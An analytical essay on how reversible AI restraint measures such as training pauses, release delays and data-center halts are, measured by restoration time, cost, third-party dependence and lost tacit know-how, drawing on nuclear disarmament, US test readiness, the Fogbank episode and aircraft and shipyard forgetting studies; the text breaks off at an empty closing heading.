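# How reversible is an AI restraint measure? Time, cost, third parties and lost know-how

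## What reversible means, and the four axes for measuring it

An AI restraint measure is a deliberate step by which a developer or a state does less frontier AI work than it could. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the large models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company may withhold a finished model from the public, stop training one, or agree with its competitors never to train one above a certain size. A government may stop the construction of data centers, and a chipmaker may stop selling to a country. A measure is more reversible the more readily the restrained activity can return to its earlier level after the decision to lift the measure.

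In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia resisted it, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The commentary concludes from that month's summit between the American and Chinese presidents that neither government intends to slow down. Any early step is therefore likely to come from one company or state acting before the others, and that company or state has reason to ask how it could reverse the step.

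### The stages of AI work and the four measures

Frontier AI work begins with data centers, buildings that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips and the power lines and cooling they need. A developer needs land, permits, a grid connection and the chips before it can run any calculations. It then uses the data center to pretrain a model. During pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. A large pretraining run can occupy a cluster of chips for months.

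Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model is released when people outside the company can use it, either through the company's servers or by downloading the weights. It is sold when the company charges for it, in particular countries and under their laws. A laboratory normally has several models at different stages at once, so a measure that stops one stage does not necessarily stop the others.

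Four measures recur in the debate. A pause on releases comes late, when the model's weights are already on a server and the developer withholds the model from the public. Caps and pauses on training apply to both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A cap limits the computation a developer may use to train one model, whereas a pause stops the run for a time. A halt to construction affects data centers and every model that would have run in them. Leaving a market ends sales there, whether the firm sells chips or access to models.

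What remains when each stage stops gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to resume. A trained model is a file that doesn't degrade in storage. Developers also save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so a paused run can in principle resume from the last copy. When a building is left half-finished, contractors take other jobs and permits expire. Lost customers have usually bought from someone else. These first guesses leave out how people and rivals respond while a measure is in force.

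### Why a first mover wants a way back

*US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Indian Express, describes how the first laboratory or country to show restraint may lose by it. A laboratory that delays a product or withholds a powerful capability may give its competitors an advantage when several of them are competing for users and preparing to list on the stock market. A country that restricts its own laboratories may give another country the advantage. The Brussels Times calls a slowdown confined to American laboratories a "unilateral handicap".

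A laboratory that stops first, hoping others will follow, risks less if it can resume quickly. If it can resume within a month of seeing that nobody has followed, it risks that month and whatever it gave up while waiting. If resuming takes two years, its position relative to its rivals depends on whether they stop too.

Nuclear disarmament raises the same problem. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo observe in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2011) that nuclear-armed states may be more reluctant to disarm if they know they could never go back on it. They cite Jonathan Schell, who argued that a shared ability to rebuild would deter cheating, since the other states could quickly follow. They also value predictability, because a state that can estimate how long a rival would need to rebuild can plan around that figure. A laboratory can likewise plan around knowing that its competitor needs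 at least six months to restart. People disagree, however, about whether the other side should want a promise that its maker can easily take back.

### Where the idea comes from

The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits states to work toward nuclear disarmament, and the final document of its 2000 review conference included a principle of irreversibility. For the next decade, hardly anyone worked out what that principle meant. Cliff and colleagues, writing for the Swiss foreign ministry, proposed a scale that runs from steps a state could readily reverse to steps it could reverse only with great cost and difficulty and over a long time. They used a scale because no disarmament is irreversible in the ordinary sense of being impossible to undo, since a state with the materials, the industry and the knowledge can always build another bomb.

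Their scale has five levels. At level one, a state takes its warheads apart and stops producing fissile material for weapons, meaning the uranium or plutonium that makes the explosion. At level two, it also destroys the warheads' cores. At level three, it also destroys all its stocks of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, and inspectors monitor its remaining nuclear plants. At level four, it gives up every plant that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, including civilian ones. At level five, it gives up all nuclear facilities, including power reactors.

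Two observations by Cliff and colleagues about nuclear weapons apply fairly well to AI. The first is that the effect of removing something depends on what the state has left. Closing the factory that makes warhead cores is a serious setback for a state with no cores in storage, but matters little to one with many. Similarly, a pause in pretraining will take a while to hurt a laboratory that has a finished model in reserve. The second is that how fast an actor can impose a measure is a poor guide to how fast it can undo it. Cliff and colleagues describe a proposal by the nuclear policy analyst Matthew Bunn to disable warheads by pushing steel wire through a narrow tube into the hollow core until it is full. In principle, a state could disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks. To restore even one, it would have to dismantle the warhead, cut the core open, take out the wire and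 remake the core.

Later writers refined the scale. Pilat (2024), in *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, recalls the earlier benchmark that restoring a weapon should ideally take at least as much time and money as producing a new one. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, divided the path to disarmament into nine activities and estimated separately how hard each would be for a state to reverse and how hard it would be to verify. Inspectors may catch a state that is rearming, and the fear of getting caught may deter it, but as Cliff and colleagues stress, monitoring cannot by itself prevent rearmament. It is therefore right to treat verification separately, and the axes below leave it out.

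Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, offers terms for describing the middle of the scale. He adopts an international working group's distinction between "total" irreversibility, which nobody can reach, and "adequate" irreversibility, which is enough for some purpose. He also separates a state's capacity to reverse from its intent to do so. He borrows the distinction between weak and strong decline from research on how technologies disappear. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using the technology, but its materials, skills and institutions are still in place, and reversal can be straightforward. In strong decline, the equipment has been destroyed, the people with the skills have gone, and what is left no longer fits together. Under a long restraint measure, a technology could move from weak to strong decline without anyone deciding that it should.

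Disarmament scholars mostly want reversal to be hard, but David Collingridge, an early contributor to the study of science and technology, wanted it to be easy, for a reason unrelated to weapons. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, change has become expensive and slow. He gave the example of the car. Nobody in 1908 could foresee leaded petrol and smog, and by the time everyone could see them, whole cities depended on cars. He therefore advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition, under which a decision is easy to correct if "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply"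 and imposes only small costs, which the decision-maker can eliminate quickly and at little expense.

Collingridge had the adoption of technologies in mind, but his definition also closely fits restraint measures, which are decisions that may turn out to be mistaken too. It covers the time needed to notice a mistake, the damage while it lasts, and the time and money needed to correct it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report that he called the last two response time and control cost, meaning the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Time to restore and cost to restore derive directly from these terms. Damage while the mistake lasts becomes holding cost, discussed below. The time needed to notice the mistake is left out, because time is measured here only from the decision to lift the measure.

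Croy objects that if nobody in 1908 could foresee the effects of the car, nobody could have estimated the cost of correcting them either, so advice to choose the path that is cheapest to correct is useless just when it is needed. This objection is strong when people know nothing about a technology, but Croy himself allows that such ignorance is rare, and points out that forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than their predecessors could about the first cars. AI restraint falls somewhere between those two cases. There are records of how long power equipment takes to deliver and how permit offices have performed, but nobody has yet seen a frontier laboratory stop for five years and start again. Estimates for questions like that should be given as wide ranges.

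### The four axes

| Axis | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore | Time from the decision to lift the measure until the activity runs at its earlier level | Months, as an expected value and a bad case |
| Cost to restore | Money and labor that the actor spends on the way back | Share of the original outlay |
| Third-party dependence | How far restoration needs the consent, supply or custom of parties that the actor does not control | A list of those parties, with a mark against each one that can refuse |
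| Tacit capacity | Working know-how that people and teams hold and that documents do not fully record | Share still left |

**Time to restore.** This period starts with the decision to resume, so months of prior argument in a boardroom or a parliament do not count. In Ritchie's terms, the axis measures the actor's capacity but not its intent. That can mislead readers who want to know how long a pause will last, since a measure that engineers could undo in a week may stay in force for years if nobody orders them to undo it. To define when the period ends, "its earlier level" has to refer to a specific quantity, such as the number of chips at work on training, the megawatts under construction or the countries in which a product is on sale. Otherwise writers will disagree about whether the period ends when the first machine restarts or when the last one does.

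**Cost to restore.** Pilat's benchmark corresponds to 100 percent on this scale, where the actor would pay as much to restore what it gave up as it originally paid for it, and so has kept nothing of value. The figure can exceed 100 percent if prices have risen or someone must clear away old work first. The amount in money should be reported alongside the percentage, because even a trivial expense looks large as a percentage when the original outlay was small, as with the staff time spent launching a finished model.

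**Third-party dependence.** Reversing a measure can depend on regulators' consent, suppliers' deliveries and customers' willingness to return, and these fail in different ways. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the United States has built a de facto licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide which American models the public gets, which reach only approved users, and which stay banned. If so, an American laboratory that ends a release pause may still be unable to release its model, because officials can refuse permission. States can also interfere with customers' return. MacCarthy reports that the Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall models from Anthropic. A supplier with a long queue will eventually deliver, and one with competitors can sometimes be replaced quickly.

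Whether third parties can refuse matters more than how many are on the list. Ten suppliers with ready substitutes may be less of an obstacle than a single town council. The Brussels Times reports that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 data center projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, which shows how much power outsiders have over the construction stage of AI work. But the figure combines blocked and delayed projects, which this axis needs to separate because only a delayed project still has a completion date. An average time to restore is also meaningless if one of the possible outcomes is "never". The practical solution is to state the time assuming everyone consents, along with the chance that everyone does. If three parties must agree and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all three agree is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about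 73 percent.

**Tacit capacity.** Ritchie describes tacit knowledge as what people learn by doing the work rather than from manuals, simulations or instruction. Cliff and colleagues repeat an example from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Even with computer-controlled tools, making parts for a nuclear weapon takes highly skilled machinists who learned on the job. If a generation of them died without training successors, the next would in a sense have to reinvent the skill. This prospect alarmed the US Congress in the 1990s, when the country's weapons laboratories began to lose expertise. Frontier training runs presumably also depend on tacit knowledge, held by engineers who can tell from the shape of a curve that something has gone wrong and have a fair idea which of many possible causes to check first.

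Lost know-how is the hardest axis to quantify because it can't be counted directly. Estimates have to rely on proxies, such as the share of the team behind the last full-scale run that still works for the laboratory, or the share of the necessary tasks that the remaining staff can do without help. Both can mislead, since a team that keeps 90 percent of its members can still fail at a run if it loses the one person who understood how the chips communicate. Neither proxy measures how fast a team relearns, which probably varies by skill.

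### Adding up the delays

Time to restore usually has several components, and the total depends on how long each one takes and whether they can overlap. Suppose a developer halts a data center for long enough that its permits lapse, its equipment orders go to other buyers and its specialists take other jobs. To resume, it needs nine months for new permits, six for equipment and four for rehiring. If the developer can start on all three at once, the site is ready after nine months, when the permits arrive. If each step has to wait for the one before it, the site takes 19 months.

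Those two figures are the limits. The total time for any set of tasks lies between the longest single task and the sum of them all, depending on which tasks have to wait for others. If the equipment maker won't accept an order until the permits arrive, but rehiring can go on at the same time, the total is 9 + 6 = 15 months. A list of delays that omits these dependencies leaves the total uncertain by a factor of two, even if every delay is correct.

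Running restoration tasks in parallel saves time, but uncertainty about the individual delays raises the average total. Suppose that permits take eight months nine times out of ten and eighteen months otherwise, which averages nine. Equipment takes four months four times out of five and fourteen otherwise, which averages six. Rehiring always takes four. The average restoration then takes about 10.1 months, longer than the nine-month average for permits alone, because late equipment can hold up the site even when the permits come through on time, while early equipment can't make up for a late permit.

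That is why the axis includes a bad case as well as the expected time. If we define the bad case as the time the developer would exceed in at most one of twenty attempts, it is 18 months for the parallel plan and 26 for the sequential plan, compared with expected times of 10 and 19 months. A laboratory that will run out of money in a year should judge the parallel plan by its bad case rather than its expected time.

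### For how long, and for whom

A measure's reversibility profile is the set of its values on the four axes, for a stated duration and actor. The values mean little without that information.

How reversible a measure is depends heavily on how long it has been in place. If the developer in the invented case had changed its mind after three weeks, its permits would still have been valid, its orders still in the queue and its specialists still on the payroll, and restoration might have taken a few days. Cliff and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical state that dismantles its last warhead and changes its mind a year later. By then it may well have decided to destroy its stocks of fissile material and its enrichment plants, but it will hardly have had time to do so, and most of what it needs is still there. Know-how follows a similar pattern. Ritchie notes that remnants of a dismantled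 system tend to survive for a transitional period, and that the chance to pass skills on to newcomers shrinks over time. There is no reason to expect the decline to be steady. A permit is valid until the day it lapses, and a team may stay together for months and then leave within a fortnight.

Whether the actor is a laboratory or a country matters most for people and suppliers. Suppose one American laboratory stops training large models for three years while its competitors continue, and its engineers leave to join them. The laboratory loses most of its tacit capacity, but the country loses almost none, because the engineers are still doing the same work. If the whole country stops, hardly any engineers stay in practice except abroad, and a supplier that could have withstood the loss of one customer may close its production line. A country also has the advantage that it can change its own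 permit laws, so a permit office that counts as a third party for a laboratory may not count as one for the government. A profile drawn up for a laboratory therefore can't be used to predict the profile of a national halt, even if both stop the same activity for the same number of months.

Cost to restore should also be kept separate from holding cost, which is what the actor pays or forgoes while the measure is in force. Holding cost includes lost revenue, rent on an idle building and salaries for engineers with nothing to train. A measure that is ruinously expensive to maintain can still be trivial to lift, as a pause on selling a company's best product would be. Someone who confused the two costs would wrongly call that pause hard to reverse.

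The two costs are still connected, because an actor can often reduce one by accepting more of the other. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when the cost of correction is unknown in advance, so that little money is lost if the choice proves wrong. He also warned that flexibility is generally expensive. In disarmament, the issue arises when a state mothballs plants so that they can quickly resume work. Cliff and colleagues cite George Perkovich and James Acton, who asked how long weapons establishments that already struggle to recruit could maintain this standby capacity.

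In an invented example, keeping an idle construction team on the payroll costs $5 million a month, while letting it go and hiring a new one later costs a one-time $60 million and means waiting four months for the new team. Keeping the team is cheaper only if the halt lasts less than twelve months. When the end of the halt depends on what rivals do, the developer normally has to choose without knowing how long the halt will last. If it keeps the team and the halt drags on, the profile will show a low cost to restore, but the developer will have spent many times that amount on payroll, which is recorded under another heading.

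### Getting the activity back and getting the position back

So far, restoration has meant that the activity returns to its old level, which is absolute restoration. Relative restoration means that the actor returns to its old position against rivals. An actor can fully achieve the first without the second. A laboratory that has paused a training run may have every chip busy again within days of deciding to resume, but if a competitor used the pause to overtake it, the laboratory may never regain its lead.

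A pause can shrink a leader's advantage over a rival even if work restarts smoothly. Let *L* be the leader's advantage in months of progress, *d* the length of the pause in months, and *r* the rival's speed during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed. If the leader makes no progress during the pause, its advantage when it resumes is *L* − *r* × *d*. With an initial advantage of six and a half months and a six-month pause, the leader resumes half a month ahead of a rival that worked at full speed, or three and a half months ahead of one that worked at half speed. If both then move at the same pace, the gap stays the same. To win back six lost months, the leader would have to move faster than its rival, and at 25 percent faster this would take two years.

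The outcome then depends on *r*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates what drives it for the United States and China. The article puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if they had no American lead to follow. It compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven. If the leader slows, the rival gets less of this help, so its speed should fall as well.

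The effect depends on what the leader holds back. ChinaTalk expects that with limits on inputs such as computing power, the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but not all of it. Release delays would probably preserve the lead and might even widen it, because American laboratories would keep building in private while their followers had fewer new models to learn from. In the notation above, the leader would not have stood still at all. These are one outlet's estimates, and they depend mainly on how much of Chinese progress comes from following, which no outsider can observe directly. Still, they show that a measure's relative effect can differ in size and even in direction from what its absolute restoration time suggests.

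Commercial position is also hard to measure. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many competing models, fell from about 70 percent to closer to 30 percent in a year. The newspaper attributes the drop to Chinese competitors that charge a small fraction of the American price, not to any pause. If an American laboratory had withheld its models during that year, observers might have blamed its whole loss on the measure. Relative restoration should therefore be judged against where the actor would have stood without the measure. That is always a guess, and the actor's old position is at best an approximation of it.

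Negotiators still care about relative restoration. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, holds that China will not agree to any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The four axes measure absolute restoration, which is what an actor can do with its own chips, money and people. Any statement about relative position has to be made separately, with the rival named.

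### Do the axes overlap?

One objection is that the four axes overlap. Time and cost are results of the other two, because dependence on outsiders and lost know-how make restoration slow and expensive. If a permit office holds up a data center for nine months, the delay counts under time to restore and the office counts under third parties. Adding up the four scores would therefore count the same obstacle twice.

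Collingridge's own work also mixes predictors of inflexibility with measures of it. Genus and Stirling list the signs by which he recognized inflexible technologies: long lead time, large unit size, capital intensity and dependence on specialized infrastructure. A technology has these features from the beginning, and they predict the slow response and high control cost that society discovers later. Adding a predictor, such as the size of a power station, to the cost of correcting a mistake about it would not produce a meaningful measurement.

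The complaint is a good argument against adding the axes together, so a profile should stay a profile. But it should still include the causes, because they show which delays money can shorten, and the results alone cannot show that. In the invented data center, permits take nine months, equipment six and rehiring four. If the tasks run in sequence, paying a premium to cut the equipment wait to three months reduces restoration from 19 months to 16. If they run in parallel, restoration still takes nine months, because the site has to wait for the permits anyway. At a second site, where the permits are still valid and equipment takes nine months, restoration also takes nine months, but the owner can pay to shorten it, whereas the owner of the first site can only wait or lobby.

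Money can restore lost know-how only in some cases. A high enough salary will bring an experienced engineer back from a competitor. But if nobody has done the work for years, the money has to pay for people to relearn it, and much of what they need to learn comes only from failed runs. Knowing why a measure is hard to reverse also helps predict how its profile will change if it lasts longer than planned, which can't be predicted from a single figure in months. For example, skills fade with disuse, and an official who would consent to a reversal today may have a successor who will not.

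A more awkward gap in the scheme is that third parties and lost know-how are not the only things that make a measure hard to reverse. Ritchie's account of how technical systems break down lists materials and institutions alongside skills, as well as the shared meanings that made the work seem worth doing. Scrapped equipment is counted here only as cost and time. A change in belief, such as a laboratory's staff coming to think that large training runs are wrong, would barely be counted at all, although it might delay a reversal longer than any permit office could.

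## How know-how decays in a long halt: US nuclear weapons, shipyards and aircraft

AI developers have so far halted work for only weeks at a time, which is too short to show how quickly a team loses its tacit capacity, the working know-how that documents do not fully record. Evidence on long halts therefore has to come from other industries. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 but kept the option of resuming, and its officials have repeatedly had to say how long a restart would take. Economists have also used records of the labor spent on each ship or plane to estimate how much production experience shipyards and an aircraft factory lost each month. Depending on the estimate, a factory would keep either most of its experience after a year's halt or almost none.

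### The halt in nuclear testing since 1992

In an underground nuclear test, crews lower a device and its instruments down a deep shaft, seal the shaft and set off a full nuclear explosion. The instruments must transmit their readings before the blast destroys them. The United States held its last test, in Nevada, on September 23, 1992. Congress then imposed a temporary moratorium, which President Clinton extended. In 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, but the Senate has never approved it.

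The halt stopped the explosions but left most of the surrounding work in place. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the country's warheads, maintains them without explosive testing. Its scientists model explosions on supercomputers and run subcritical experiments in tunnels under the Nevada site, using chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some of the skills needed for a test have therefore stayed in use. An AI laboratory that stopped large training runs but kept studying and serving its existing models would be in a similar position.

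Officials measure readiness to conduct a nuclear test as the time from the president's order to the explosion, which matches the definition of time to restore. A directive that President Clinton signed in November 1993 required the Energy Department to be able to test within two to three years. A decade later Congress told the department to shorten this to 18 months, but that deadline did not last. The trade publication Exchange Monitor later reported a three-year deadline, still based on the Clinton directive.

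NNSA's plan for fiscal year 2018 estimated that a simple test would take six to ten months if officials waived the usual rules, a fully instrumented test of an existing design 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability 60 months. In May 2020 a Pentagon official said the agency could be ready in a matter of months, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Could Be Ready for Underground Nuke Test in ‘Months’* (2020). He was presumably referring to a simple test. The estimates differ mainly because they are for different kinds of test, and none covers a return to the pace of the 1980s, when the country set off about fifteen explosions a year.

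The main figure is better read as a target that NNSA believes it can meet than as evidence that the know-how has survived. It has hardly changed in three decades, but it began as a presidential requirement, and NNSA has never checked it by carrying out a restart.

The cost of this readiness is hard to estimate because, according to Exchange Monitor, NNSA has no centrally managed program for it. In the mid-2000s, when the department was working toward being ready within 18 months, it asked Congress for roughly $15 million to $30 million a year for this work. The money covered preparation beyond the laboratories, tunnels and staff that the weapons program needed anyway. An AI laboratory with no other use for its training team would have to count the team's whole payroll as the cost of staying ready.

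NNSA would also need help from others to carry out a president's order to test. It assumes that the president would first declare a national emergency or something similar, and that officials would waive any laws and regulations that would hinder the test. Congress would have to pay for whatever the existing budget did not cover. Most of these third parties belong to the same government as NNSA, an advantage no AI laboratory has.

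Ritchie describes how the US struggled to keep experienced staff and lost nuclear expertise in the 1990s, even though the weapons were still in service and nobody had decided to dismantle the weapons complex. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and no large purchase required their attention. The armed services had no single career track for nuclear specialists. The Pentagon folded its Defense Nuclear Agency into a larger body, where nuclear weapons were one of four missions. By the end of the decade, critics complained that nobody had a plan to retain nuclear skills, and some spoke of "erosion by design". Designers at the laboratories had gained their practical knowledge over decades by developing and exploding weapons, and newcomers could no longer learn that way.

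The government eventually acted to stop the losses, which in Ritchie's terms kept a weak decline from becoming a strong one. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan* now requires NNSA to cover human capital and test readiness in a plan it updates every year. But a designer who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026, so almost everyone who held a senior post during a test has reached retirement age.

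On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to begin immediately, "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would involve the other parts of a weapon, without a nuclear explosion. No explosion had followed by the end of that year. The episode can't be used to estimate how long a restart takes, because it never became clear that the government had decided on one.

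### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in several American warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on its submarines. Outside analysts believe that it is an aerogel, a very light, porous solid, and that it sits between the two stages of the warhead. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989 and then shut down the production building. In 2000 NNSA began a program to extend the life of the W76 and needed new Fogbank for it.

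The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left. NNSA saw the risk early and sensibly planned to build a new production building well ahead of time, practice on a small pilot plant that still existed, and develop a substitute material as a last resort, but it carried out little of the plan on schedule. When engineers finally had a working process in 2007, tests revealed problems with the material.

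The Los Alamos laboratory later explained that the process had failed because the original version depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which nobody in the 1970s or 1980s had known mattered. By the time production resumed, suppliers were cleaning that ingredient more thoroughly and removing the impurity. Once the engineers understood this, they could control the quality of Fogbank better than their predecessors had.

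NNSA succeeded in 2008, about eight years after the warhead program began. The auditors put the cost of solving the production problems at $69 million, and the agency spent another $23 million on the substitute. Recovering the knowledge itself took less than eight years, because part of that time went to a delayed building and to practice the agency had postponed.

The general craft of making Fogbank was tacit knowledge that left with the workforce, as is often said, and the few surviving records did not convey it. But the retired workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have passed this on, and even a perfect archive would not have contained it. If the plant had kept running, the first batch made with the cleaner ingredient would presumably have come out wrong, and experienced staff could have compared it with the previous one. After a gap of more than a decade,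 the building, staff and ingredients were all new, and any of them could have been at fault.

AI training has the same weakness in principle. A laboratory that stops for two years may come back to different chips, new versions of the software that connects them and a changed collection of training text. Its old settings may have worked only because of a detail of the old equipment that nobody wrote down.

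### Can a weapon be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded from such losses that nuclear weapons would be partly uninvented if testing stopped and designers did not pass on their judgment. Politicians often say that the bomb cannot be uninvented because its principles are in every physics library. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, argued that designers also need judgment, for instance about which simplifications in a computer model are harmless. Designers acquire this judgment by working alongside experienced colleagues and seeing how their colleagues' predictions compare with real explosions.

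They supported this with two historical cases. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists did not test a copy until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took almost six years to get from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test, in October 1952. If written information were enough, these projects should have gone much faster than the original American one.

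Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years however good the designers are, so a delay in the whole project is weak evidence of how long the design work held it up. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory tested design alone by asking a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. They never built it, so the experiment doesn't show how much trouble they would have had in the workshop, where much of the tacit knowledge lies.

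Anyone restarting halted work would also know that it can be done. Ritchie draws on research into abandoned technologies to argue that people can reconnect dormant materials, skills and institutions partly because others have done so before.

The uninvention argument is strongest as a claim that lost know-how causes delay. The US government, despite its wealth and an intact weapons program, lost the ability to make one material, Fogbank, and regained it only after years of work and tens of millions of dollars. For an AI restraint measure, the speed of recovery is usually what matters in practice, since a laboratory that needs three years to recover its skills may have lost its business by then.

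### Measured rates of forgetting

Economists have tried to put a number on the speed of the loss. They start from the learning curve, which the engineer T. P. Wright described in 1936: the labor needed to build an aircraft falls by about 20 percent each time the number already built doubles. The curve counts all past production equally, however long ago it took place. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) changed it so that old experience fades:

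K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K is the firm's stock of experience, q is its monthly output, and λ is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and K is the firm's total output to date. Productivity, meaning output per hour of labor, is proportional to K to the power b. With b = 0.3, doubling K raises productivity by 23 percent, which is close to Wright's curve.

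If a firm steadily makes q units a month, its stock eventually settles at q/(1 − λ), where it forgets as much each month as it learns. At ten units a month, the stock settles at 250 units (25 months of output) if λ is 0.96, but at 40 units (four months of output) if λ is 0.75. In a complete halt q is zero, so after n months the firm has λⁿ of its old stock.

Argote and colleagues applied the formula to monthly output and labor figures from American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a post by the blogger kingcnut that follows a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, gives their result as a loss of 15 to 25 percent a month. The often-quoted λ of 0.75 is therefore at the fast end of that range.

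The best-documented case is Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of which the company built 250 between 1970 and 1984. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses Lockheed's labor records, which were complete for 238 of the planes. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labor, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Labor per plane then rose, whereas a simple learning curve predicts that it would keep falling. Orders were erratic, and output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard reasoned that Lockheed lost experience when it laid people off in slack periods, and had to train new workers when orders recovered.

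A model in which experience fades explained more than three quarters of the variation in labor hours that the simple curve had left unexplained. Benkard estimated λ at 0.960 (standard error 0.003), which means that 61 percent of the stock of experience survives a year. He also tested whether a 1977 strike, the cost of changing the production rate or input prices could explain the rise in labor hours, and none did.

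The table shows what the two values of λ imply for a complete halt. Its last two columns use b = 0.3, an assumption in line with the traditional curve, and b = 0.63, which Benkard estimated once he allowed for forgetting.

| λ per month | Stock left after six weeks | Stock left after a year | Productivity after a year, b = 0.3 | Productivity after a year, b = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 65% | 3% | 35% | 11% |
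| 0.96 | 94% | 61% | 86% | 73% |

At λ = 0.96, a six-week pause would hardly matter. At 0.75, it would erase a third of the stock, though with b = 0.3 productivity would still be at 88 percent of its old level. Benkard estimated λ and b together, so anyone who uses his λ should also use his b, which raises the loss of productivity after a year from 14 percent to 27 percent.

The formula also implies that a firm that forgets quickly relearns quickly, because its stock of know-how depends on only the last few months of work. If a firm with steady output stops for a year and then returns at once to its old rate of output, hiring whatever extra labor that takes, its recovery time depends on λ. With b = 0.3, it regains 95 percent of its old productivity after about six months if λ is 0.75, but only after about 22 months if λ is 0.96. The firm that forgets faster loses much more productivity during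 the halt but recovers sooner, so a high decay rate does not by itself mean a long time to restore.

### Why the estimates disagree

Economists infer forgetting indirectly, when a firm needs more labor than the learning curve predicts, so any other cause of extra labor that they fail to account for will look like forgetting. Forgetting is even harder to identify when production is steady. As Benkard points out, data from a steady military program might fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting about as well as a 25 percent rate with some forgetting.

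The Liberty ship estimates of forgetting were vulnerable to changes in the mix of ships that each yard was building. A yard that moves some of its workers to an unfamiliar vessel will see its hours rise even if nobody has forgotten anything. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives to allow for these changes. He found rates of forgetting far below the earlier estimates and concluded that the true rates "may well be zero". Hidalgo's book, as cited by kingcnut, gives a rate of 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave between 48 and 69 percent of the know-how after a year.

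The Liberty shipyards may also have learned less than economists had thought, in which case they would have had less to forget. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) showed that estimates of learning changed once he included the yards' investment in equipment, and that some of the measured gains came at the expense of the ships' quality.

Benkard's result has met a similar challenge. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, argued that studies can greatly overestimate forgetting if they omit important variables. Their model included shortages of labor and parts, and according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, it closely matched the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, without assuming any forgetting. For the L-1011, they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and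 used a substitute measure. Forgetting then played a much smaller role, though not necessarily none. The substitute may also have captured some effects of lost experience, so the L-1011 dispute is harder to settle than the MD-80 one.

It seems safest to treat 0.75 as too pessimistic and 0.96 as a reasonable lower bound for industries of this kind, with the true value possibly close to 1. Benkard estimated his λ from an L-1011 line whose output varied but never stopped during the period he studied, so applying it to a year-long halt is an extrapolation. A constant λ also implies that a long enough halt would reduce the stock of know-how to nothing, which cannot be right for a firm that still has its drawings and machines.

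Part of Lockheed's loss also came from a labor contract that let senior workers move into better jobs as they opened up and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. Filling one vacancy could therefore shift as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. In principle, a company can influence its own λ. Benkard suggests it might keep underused workers through a slack period or arrange in advance to get them back.

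### What carries over to AI laboratories

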